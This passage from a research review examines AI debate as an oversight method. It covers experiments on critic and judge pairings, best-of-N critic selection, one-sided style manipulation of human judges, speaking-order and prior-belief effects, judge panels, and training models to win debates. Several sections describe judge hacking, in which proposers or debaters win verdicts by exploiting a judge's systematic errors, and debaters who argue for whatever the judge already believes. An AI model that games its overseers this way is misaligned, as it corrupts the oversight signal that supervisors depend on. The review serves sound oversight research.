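| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
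| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

Elasky and colleagues count five gains out of eight because they compare debate with consultancy. The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears when the baseline is a judge who sees only the solution. Consultancy had made that judge less accurate by leading it to accept wrong answers, and debate only reversed that loss. For the weakest pair, debate in mathematics left the judge five points worse than seeing the solution alone.

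The gains in the other rows are large for this literature. Most came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first statement changed almost nothing. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt, because consultancy improved.

The gains from debate tracked how much better the critic was at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge looking at the same solution alone. The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs gained on code. Debate helped the larger Qwen pair, whose debater solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, but not the gpt-oss pair, where the gap was 8.7 points, or the smaller Qwen pair, where it was 13.2. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than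 its judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* acknowledges that this pattern is plausible rather than established, since the original analysis had only five pairings.

The judge must also check what the critic says. Among the correct verdicts in a review of transcripts, judges in the successful pairings had done their own checking in at least 90% of debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the other debates, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

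Those rates are for correct verdicts only. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge deferring uncritically to a critic that is better at the task. In the successful pairings from the original analysis, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's.

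Here the verdict follows the debater, but this does no harm because the critic is free to say what it thinks. Julian Michael, commenting on the post by Elasky and colleagues, objected that a critic who is allowed to agree isn't an opponent, and that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". That seems right, since a judge that copies an honest critic would do badly with a critic that is trying to win. Michael also worried that macro-F1 favors debate because it rewards judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate still beat consultancy on plain accuracy, by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five pairings they count as gains.

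In an earlier post, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judges' verdicts over consultancy in either model family. Together with the later results, this suggests that debate starts to help once models are good enough. But the judge also changed with every step up in debater strength, so we can't tell from these results whether the stronger debaters or the different judges made the difference.

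### Letting the critic pick its best argument

When a better model argues both sides of a debate, it is hard to tell which side's improvement matters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two in 2026 with a very thorough form of best-of-N sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct for every combination.

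With all these scores in hand, one can calculate what a choosier proposer or critic would have done. Rank the N solutions from worst (1) to best (N) in the judge's eyes, and suppose the proposer draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the best. The chance that it submits the solution with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being submitted after one draw and an 18% chance after ten. Reversing the ranking gives the critic's choices.

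Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the submitted solutions rather than the judge's accuracy, arguing that a judge that makes many errors can still push a proposer in the right direction if its scores are informative on average. On programming problems without a critic, a more selective proposer convinced the judge more often but was correct less often, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

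Making the critic more selective had almost no effect on any of the three tasks. One possible reason, given in a follow-up comment on the post, is that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

One pair of critiques concerns a problem about a tree with N arms of length M, which asks how many steps a random walker starting at the centre needs on average to visit every point. The proposed solution used a wrong formula, which gives 6 for two arms of length one. The weaker critique also gave the true value as 6, so it found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a successful counterexample, but the true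 value is 5, since the walker takes one step to reach the first tip and then four on average to reach the other. The stronger critique correctly rejected the formula but relied on a false number, which the judge did not catch. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it could not write out the calculation first. On the programming problems, though, letting it reason before answering changed the overall results very little.

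The main experiment used only 28 questions, which Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. The critics had to write without thinking first, so they often listed several imaginary flaws before a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Arcadia Alignment don't rule out that a better critic would help on harder questions or against a proposer under more pressure to win.

### The slopes side by side

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Range of debater strength | Change in accuracy |
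|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY, story hidden | GPT-4-Turbo | 20 variants of four models | Rises strongly |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Three tasks, article hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 | Rises slightly |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Five tasks, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same | No clear change |
| Engels and colleagues | TruthfulQA, QuALITY, PrOntoQA | Many models | Many models | Roughly flat |
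| Elasky and colleagues | Code and mathematics, nothing hidden | Qwen3-4B, then Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-35B, then Qwen3.5-122B | Macro-F1 rises from 0.739 to 0.833 (code) and from 0.575 to 0.690 (mathematics), but the judge improved too |
| Arcadia Alignment | Code, puzzles and proofs, nothing hidden | Qwen3.6-35B | Critic's best of 1 to best of 10 | Almost no change in proposer accuracy |

The only steep rise in judge accuracy that is clearly due to stronger debaters comes from a task where the judge depends on them for evidence. However, none of these experiments shows the clear fall in accuracy that one would expect from stronger debaters if persuasive skill mainly helped liars.

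All the debates in the table are fairly free-form. The debaters argue in prose, and unlike the protocols from the theoretical work, the rules don't require them to break a claim into parts that a person can check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Why a slope might be flat

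A flat slope could mean that the honesty premise is false, or that the experiment had no chance of showing a rise.

Judge accuracy sometimes has little room to improve. On the Elo scale, increasing the truth advantage from 0 to 100 points raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 64%, but increasing it from 400 to 500 points raises accuracy only from 91% to 95%. An experiment with 57 debates per task is too small to detect the second change. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were 88% accurate, already close to people who had read the story, so even much better debaters could hardly have helped them. Wrong answer keys further reduce the highest accuracy a judge can reach. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of questions because the recorded answers were too often wrong.

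The truth advantage has no upper limit, so measuring it avoids the ceiling on accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found that, on the tasks with no hidden information, the truth advantage didn't clearly grow either. The ceiling therefore can't be the whole explanation for those tasks, although a truth advantage is hard to estimate precisely when the honest side wins nearly every debate.

Weak debaters are another possible reason that judge accuracy doesn't measurably change with debater strength. Best-of-4 sampling improves a debater only slightly, and the effect may be too small to measure. Poor lying can also hide an effect, because judge accuracy is already high when lies are easy to spot. A stronger model argues better for the truth but also lies better, and the two improvements can cancel out. The dishonest models in the NYU code debates were easy to catch, and according to *NYU Code Debates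 Update/Postmortem*, the honest ones also made too many mistakes on harder questions. An experiment like that gives little evidence about capable debaters in either direction.

The judge may be too weak to use the arguments it hears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, credits Irving and Askell with the earlier argument that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. It warns that a less capable model may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts become a very noisy training signal. Gemma 7B fits that description, and so does the Qwen3-4B judge, which made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it did try to check the critic. But in their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a deliberately weakened judge benefited more from extra debate rounds than the standard one. Debate probably helps most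 when a judge's ability is in a middle range, too low to solve the problem but high enough to follow someone else's solution. If so, an experiment with a single judge may find no benefit just because that judge falls outside the range.

Finally, the judge may already know the answer. This is the most convincing explanation for the flat slope in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. The truth advantage was large even with the weakest debaters and didn't clearly grow with debater strength, as one would expect if the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly gave the answer it would have given without a debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise a similar doubt about another oversight method. They reanalysed a study in which that method had seemed to help, and suggest that evaluators may have answered for themselves whenever they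 knew the answer.

A knowledgeable judge can still gain or lose accuracy from debate. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical topics, with several models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Prior knowledge alone can't explain such different results, since the two judges started at almost the same accuracy.

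To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to vary the judge's knowledge and ability independently. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 2026 post, describes a design that does this. It uses models of different sizes and invented subject matter, so the experimenter controls how much the judge knows. With existing question sets, a simpler option is to ask the judge each question several times before the debate and measure the slope only on questions where its answers are no better than guesses.

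## Experiments that alter one side or the judge's prior belief

Varying the debaters' strength shows only indirectly what the verdicts depend on. A more direct test keeps the question and its true answer fixed, as a swap test does, and changes one side's style, the speaking order or the judge's prior opinion.

### Changing the style of one side

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how style affects human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They chose four short detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

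Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles: anchoring (treating an early fact as the reference point for everything else), verbosity, logical fallacies and professional-sounding jargon. For every story, they wrote two versions of each style for the true side and two for the false side. With one unaltered debate for each of the four stories, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 dialogues. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading too fast. The remaining 369 judged one debate each and got a small bonus if they picked the right side.

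| Side with the altered style | Judges | Share choosing side A |
|---|---|---|
| Side A (speaks first) | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B (speaks second) | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

The altered side won 58.6% of its debates, compared with about half expected if style made no difference. That is an average shift of 8.6 points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Moving the style from side B to side A raised side A's share of the verdicts by twice that, about 17 points.

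In the last row of the table, side A oddly did slightly better with no alteration than with one in its favour. But only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so side A's result in them could easily be off by 10 points. The comparison between the two placements of the style is more reliable.

The judges' verdicts hardly depended on the truth. Judges were right in about 52% of all the debates and 51% of the unaltered ones, so debate was already failing on these stories before anyone altered a side. This is probably due in part to the choice of such a suspicious-looking innocent person. The low accuracy also makes the effect of style larger, because judges who are close to 50% are the easiest to move. If style added the same amount to the log-odds, as in the statistical model that Liu and colleagues used, it would move the accuracy of judges who are otherwise right 90% of the time by only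 about 3 points. The experiment therefore shows that style can matter more than truth when judges can barely tell who is right, but not that it would when the honest side usually wins.

No single style had a statistically significant effect:

| Style | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
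| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The main reason is that only 72 to 76 people judged each style. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a shift of 8.6 points takes about 128 judges for each placement, or roughly 256 per style. The four estimates don't differ significantly from each other either (p = 0.96), so we can't tell whether all four styles work or only one or two produce most of the average.

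Verbosity, which has the largest estimate, also isn't purely a matter of style, because the longer version included an extra relevant reason with its own supporting facts. A judge can reasonably give that reason some weight.

### What the 8.6 points measure

Liu and colleagues screened the altered debates before any person saw them. Six language models judged each one and its unaltered counterpart. The researchers kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. In 38 of the 64 altered debates they kept, exactly one of the six models had switched.

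The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments that had already worked on a model. Versions that backfired on the models never reached the human judges, so ordinary jargon or padding would probably move people less. But a debater rewarded for winning would also keep whatever works, and it could learn from the verdicts of its human judges. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such a debater could achieve. The experiment also can't show whether training would produce these styles, because the debaters were instructed to use them.

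Another limitation is that the opponent never responds to the rewritten argument, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns unchanged to isolate the effect of style. In a live debate, the opponent could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon into plain English, which is the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. Their conclusion that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has a chance to respond therefore seems too strong.

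The judges were bad at noticing the styles. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates, but also in 49% of the unaltered ones. The 30% who correctly named the altered side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it, so this difference is weak evidence that warning judges would help. The judges who correctly named the altered side were no more accurate about the culprit, and familiarity with the technique did not protect judges from it.

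Paying attention to physical evidence may help judges, but not in every story. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the real clue is heel marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. But in a story about a missing football player, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the altered debates, 69% of the judges who cited physical evidence still chose the altered side.

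### Speaking order

Liu and colleagues also report an advantage for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two of them, so the difference could mean that those two stories were easier. The six screening models didn't favor the first speaker, choosing that side in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the unaltered debates.

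In other experiments, the second speaker has the advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared sequential debate, in which the second debater sees the first's statement before replying, with simultaneous debate, in which both write each round without seeing the other's new statement. Four models debated 145 questions in every pairing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, so a second speaker with no advantage would win about 145 and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half.

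Speaking order may not fully explain this. In the sequential debates, the debater who opened also chose which side to defend, after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with the debater's. Debaters often chose the side that this imaginary judge would like. The real judge had instructions to be objective and didn't play that character, so the first speaker may often have picked the side that the real judge found less convincing. Carro and colleagues reversed who opened, but this doesn't rule out that explanation if the opener always chooses the side.

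Speaking last probably gives the second debater some advantage, and critics in training experiments can gain from it too. Simultaneous rounds remove this advantage because both debaters finish at the same time.

With simultaneous rounds, the experimenter can also swap the two speeches within each round and show the judge the same debate again. The transcript still makes sense because neither speech in a round responds to the other, whereas swapping speeches in a sequential debate would put replies before the statements they answer.

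Argument order strongly affected the small open-weight judges in a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues. The debates were simultaneous, and each judge saw them in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama had scored 74.4% before reading any debate, so debate seemed to help it in one order and harm it in the other. Its average over both orders was about 63%, but its verdict changed with the order on at least 41% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference for either order.

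These preferences don't all favor the same side, so researchers can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. They have to measure each judge's preference in each format.

### Debaters who argue against their own view

A debater that defends a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, but most debate experiments treat it as lying. Carro and colleagues (2025) studied this using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each model for its view several times in different words, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. In the debates, every model had a higher Elo rating when arguing for the side it had favoured than when arguing against it.

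Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is rather weak, because their questions have no correct answers and so the experiment can't measure judge accuracy. If sincerity makes a debater more persuasive, a debater that sincerely holds a false view will be more persuasive too, and the judge will do worse. Sincerity helps the judge only if debaters' beliefs are usually correct, and testing that requires questions with known answers.

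The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, whoever was defending it. Language models probably share many opinions, so the judge may often already favour the side a debater believes. Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5, to compare single arguments without knowing which side their author believed. It rated the arguments that models made against their own views as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those arguments were better and still lost more often, the judge may have been following its own opinion. However, GPT-5's ratings may also be biased.

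Debaters also tend to choose the side that suits the judge, which is a separate problem. All four models changed sides much more often when they read about a judge who disagreed with them than when they knew nothing about the judge. If debaters can choose their answers during training, they may learn to argue for what the judge already thinks.

### Judges who start with a false belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19 and climate change, using questions that have correct answers. One group of human judges held mainstream beliefs and another was sceptical. Model judges were also given personas that mirrored these beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped the human judges, and the models with personas were more accurate than both the people and the models without personas. But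 most people already have opinions about these subjects, and because each participant judged several debates, one debate could affect the next verdict.

For their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics and showed each person only one debate. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger aircraft. The correct answer to one question is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, but a person who thinks nobody has ever built such an aircraft is more likely to believe that the country merely funded exploratory research in the 1970s. The researchers recorded each person's general belief about the topic and their answer to the question, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then asked the question again.

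Five versions of the experiment included 507 people. In the main result, 92 people judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people who talked to a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

With 92 people, the 57.6% accuracy after debate isn't significantly better than guessing or significantly different from the 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group also started with more wrong answers to correct. The changes in people's answers are more convincing evidence, because people in both groups switched, but only the debate group switched mostly to the right answer. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 who began with the right one (11%). Consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%) and misled 18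 of 41 (44%).

Verdicts still depended heavily on the judge's prior belief after the debate. Judges with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, and judges with a true belief improved from 62% to 70%, so the gap between them narrowed from 42 points to 26. Neither group's improvement is statistically significant by itself.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and answered a different one about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people who answered the debated question, but again this isn't significantly better than chance. The result is consistent with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all.

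Confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although consultancy had taught people nothing. Recchia and colleagues similarly found that people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. After debate, at least, more confident people were more often right. Among those who had judged debates alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those who reported a confidence of 85 or more.

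A judge may also have a prior belief about the debater, for example that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, which answered 75% of the questions correctly by itself. People who could talk to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. The arguments didn't respond to each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

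### How far human and model judges differ

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their judgments but does not help weaker models correct theirs. The difference appears smaller in their data than this conclusion implies. The table adds to the earlier GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 results and covers every judge that answered without an assigned belief, except the small open-weight models.

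| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
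| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |

Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and none of the five lost a larger share of its right ones. People gained more overall because they had more wrong answers to correct. If a judge started at 85% accuracy, then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost 11% of its right ones, as people did, its accuracy would fall to about 81%, which is close to what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.

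This comparison has weaknesses too. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones most people get wrong, and the numbers of wrong answers are small. But it does show that whether accuracy rises or falls depends partly on the judge's starting accuracy. A fair test of people against models would use questions on which both start at about 50%.

The three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, all lost accuracy on average. Only Gemma's drop, from 72% to 48%, was significant, and it happened largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever argument came first.

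To give models a false starting point, Carro and colleagues also told them which general belief to hold. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after debate and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13% to 8%. With the true belief, all four improved. For GPT-5.2 in particular, debate seems to have reinforced whichever belief it had, whereas people with false beliefs moved towards the truth.

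However, the models may not have believed anything false. They were told to answer from an assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept its assigned viewpoint may only have been following the first instruction. The results without assigned beliefs are therefore better evidence of how model judges respond to debate.

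### Panels of judges

A panel might correct the errors of individual judges, as long as its members don't all make the same ones. In the simplest of several panel designs, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident members' votes were given more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate is significant under both voting methods (p = 0.028).

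Most of the improvement comes from the debate rather than from the voting, because the individual members had also become more accurate. Voting did not remove the effect of prior beliefs either. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time in groups where most had started with a false one.

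Discussing the debate afterwards did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In another version, 127 people judged a debate and then discussed it in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52% before the debate, 63% after it and 62% after the discussion, while their confidence kept rising. In a third version, each judge discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 50% to 54% after the debate and 57% after the discussion, and neither change was significant.

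With model judges, discussion could lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigning one belief to two of them and the opposite belief to the third. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion (p = 0.022). Most of the decline came from panels in which most members had the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%. Part of that drop is due to scoring, because the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer.

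When panels didn't have to reach a consensus, their accuracy hardly changed, but members still tended to give in to the majority. Judges who were outnumbered after the debate switched 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges who were right switched somewhat more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect position may have been more persuasive, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

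Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006) in mixed panels of seven judges, which combined several model families and different demographic personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 48% after discussion. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and persona, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Increasing panel size from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy under any of the voting or discussion rules tested at both sizes.

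## Experiments that train models to win debates

None of the model debaters discussed so far learned from winning or losing, except the prover in Guan and Hou's run, which barely changed. Debate is mainly a proposal for training, so the most direct test is to reward models for winning and see what they learn to argue.

### The training loop

A model argues both sides of a question, with different instructions for each side. A judge model reads the exchange, and its verdict becomes the reward. Over thousands of debates, training makes the debating model more likely to produce arguments like the winning ones. The reward doesn't depend on the true answers, which researchers use only to check whether the verdicts or the model's answers are improving.

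The judge is usually frozen, meaning that training never changes it. A frozen judge stands in for a supervisor who can't keep up with the model. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because any change in the verdicts must come from the debaters. But because the judge doesn't change, the debaters have the whole training run to find its weaknesses.

Training is a harder test of the honesty premise than an experiment with fixed models. It can develop a strategy that the original model would almost never have used, while best-of-N sampling can only select arguments that the model already writes occasionally. Training also lets a model apply what it learned on one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment see the lack of this as a gap in their own best-of-N method, which treats each question separately and so can't reveal tricks that work on a judge whatever the question.

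Such tricks may be easier to learn than the task itself. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues repeated some of the training with only a fifth of the mathematics problems. This made a model trained on the true answers much worse at solving new problems, but a model trained on a judge's approval lost much less of its ability to win approval on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

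The measure of success depends on who chooses the answers. If the experimenter assigns them, the debaters can only become more persuasive, so training succeeds if judge accuracy rises with their skill. If a proposer chooses its own answers, training can also make those answers more accurate, which is its purpose. Judge accuracy and the accuracy of the proposer's answers can move in opposite directions.

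### An early run with Claude 2

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on debate training at Anthropic. The debaters, fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, argued over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the judge could not see the stories. Each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward for an argument was the judge's preference for its answer over the other, which made the debate zero-sum.

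This run also trained the judge, by showing it the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The arguments therefore added about 6 points to the judge's accuracy before training and 11 after it. Because these figures average over debaters of every strength, they show that a judge can learn to read debates better, but not that better debaters help it.

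The debaters became more persuasive, but judge accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters' Elo ratings rose. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because models at the time had limited ability. A test with 500 questions could also easily have missed a rise in accuracy of a few points.

When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one was defending the correct answer. The effect was noticeably smaller for the most trained judge, but it remained. The judge in the earlier worked example was swayed in a similar way. The problem doesn't show in debates between equally strong copies, but it can return during training if one role learns faster than the other.

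### Debaters that learned to quote more

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found the upward trend that Anthropic had looked for, and reported it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They also used QuALITY questions with a hidden story and assigned sides. Their debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, first trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Each debater gave two speeches and could read the opponent's first speech before writing its second.

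The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They did not train it on the new debaters' arguments.

To find out which arguments worked, they had one debater write two alternative speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate separately from each. After two turns, this gave four finished debates. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in its side, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. The model then trained on pairs of speeches for the same side, with a target that depended on the difference between their scores s₁ and s₂:

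target probability of preferring speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(s₁ − s₂)))

If two speeches score 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 80%. If they score 0.8 and 0.2, it is 98.5%. The standard version of this method, direct preference optimization, uses only which speech was better, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

The initial debater won 31% of its debates against the other saved versions, and the final one won 67%. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points between the same two versions. Accuracy improved significantly both on questions the initial model would have answered correctly and on those it would have answered incorrectly, so the gain wasn't confined to easy questions.

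The reported p-value for the gain is below 0.000001, which is hard to get from 433 test questions. A 4-point gain is about 17 extra correct verdicts. Even if no verdicts changed from correct to incorrect, a test with one debate per question would give a p-value of about 0.00002. The calculation must have used more than one debate per question, perhaps by including the debates of all the saved versions. If repeated debates on the same question were counted as independent, the reported p-value is too low, though the gain may well be real.

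Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge the two debaters in random order and had the debaters switch sides when measuring win rates. These precautions keep order and side assignment from biasing the averages, but they don't show how many verdicts depended on the order.

The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one, which probably explains much of the benefit to a judge who couldn't read the story. The result therefore supports debate in the same favorable setting as the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters and had no trouble following their reasoning.

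### What the opponent contributed

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with the usual single consultancy and two stronger versions. In the ensembled version, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the final score is the average of the two. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

| Format | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
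|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy comes from hearing a case for both answers (4 points) and reading the two cases side by side (3 points). The other 2 points come from everything else about debate, including the debaters' replies to each other. Refutation therefore seems to have helped very little here, although it was supposed to be debate's main advantage.

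Having an opponent during training may still matter. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with only one speech per side, so neither side can reply. The judge then sees the same format in debate and double consultancy, and only the training differs. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every saved debate model than with any consultancy model, although the difference from the last consultancy model wasn't significant.

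As the consultants trained, the judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to about half the time, but its accuracy didn't improve. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer words than the initial one, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

Some of what the consultants learned also worked mainly on the judge they had trained with. Arnesen and colleagues gave the arguments to GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that having an opponent discourages judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. But both judges were OpenAI models, so the test would miss any weakness they shared.

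### A critic that won against correct solutions

When debaters are assigned sides, training can't improve the answers they defend. A 2026 experiment therefore had a proposer write its own solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, while a critic argued against them. Both roles used the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either another copy of that model or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once after the solution in the shorter format, and in the longer one the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. The researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers.

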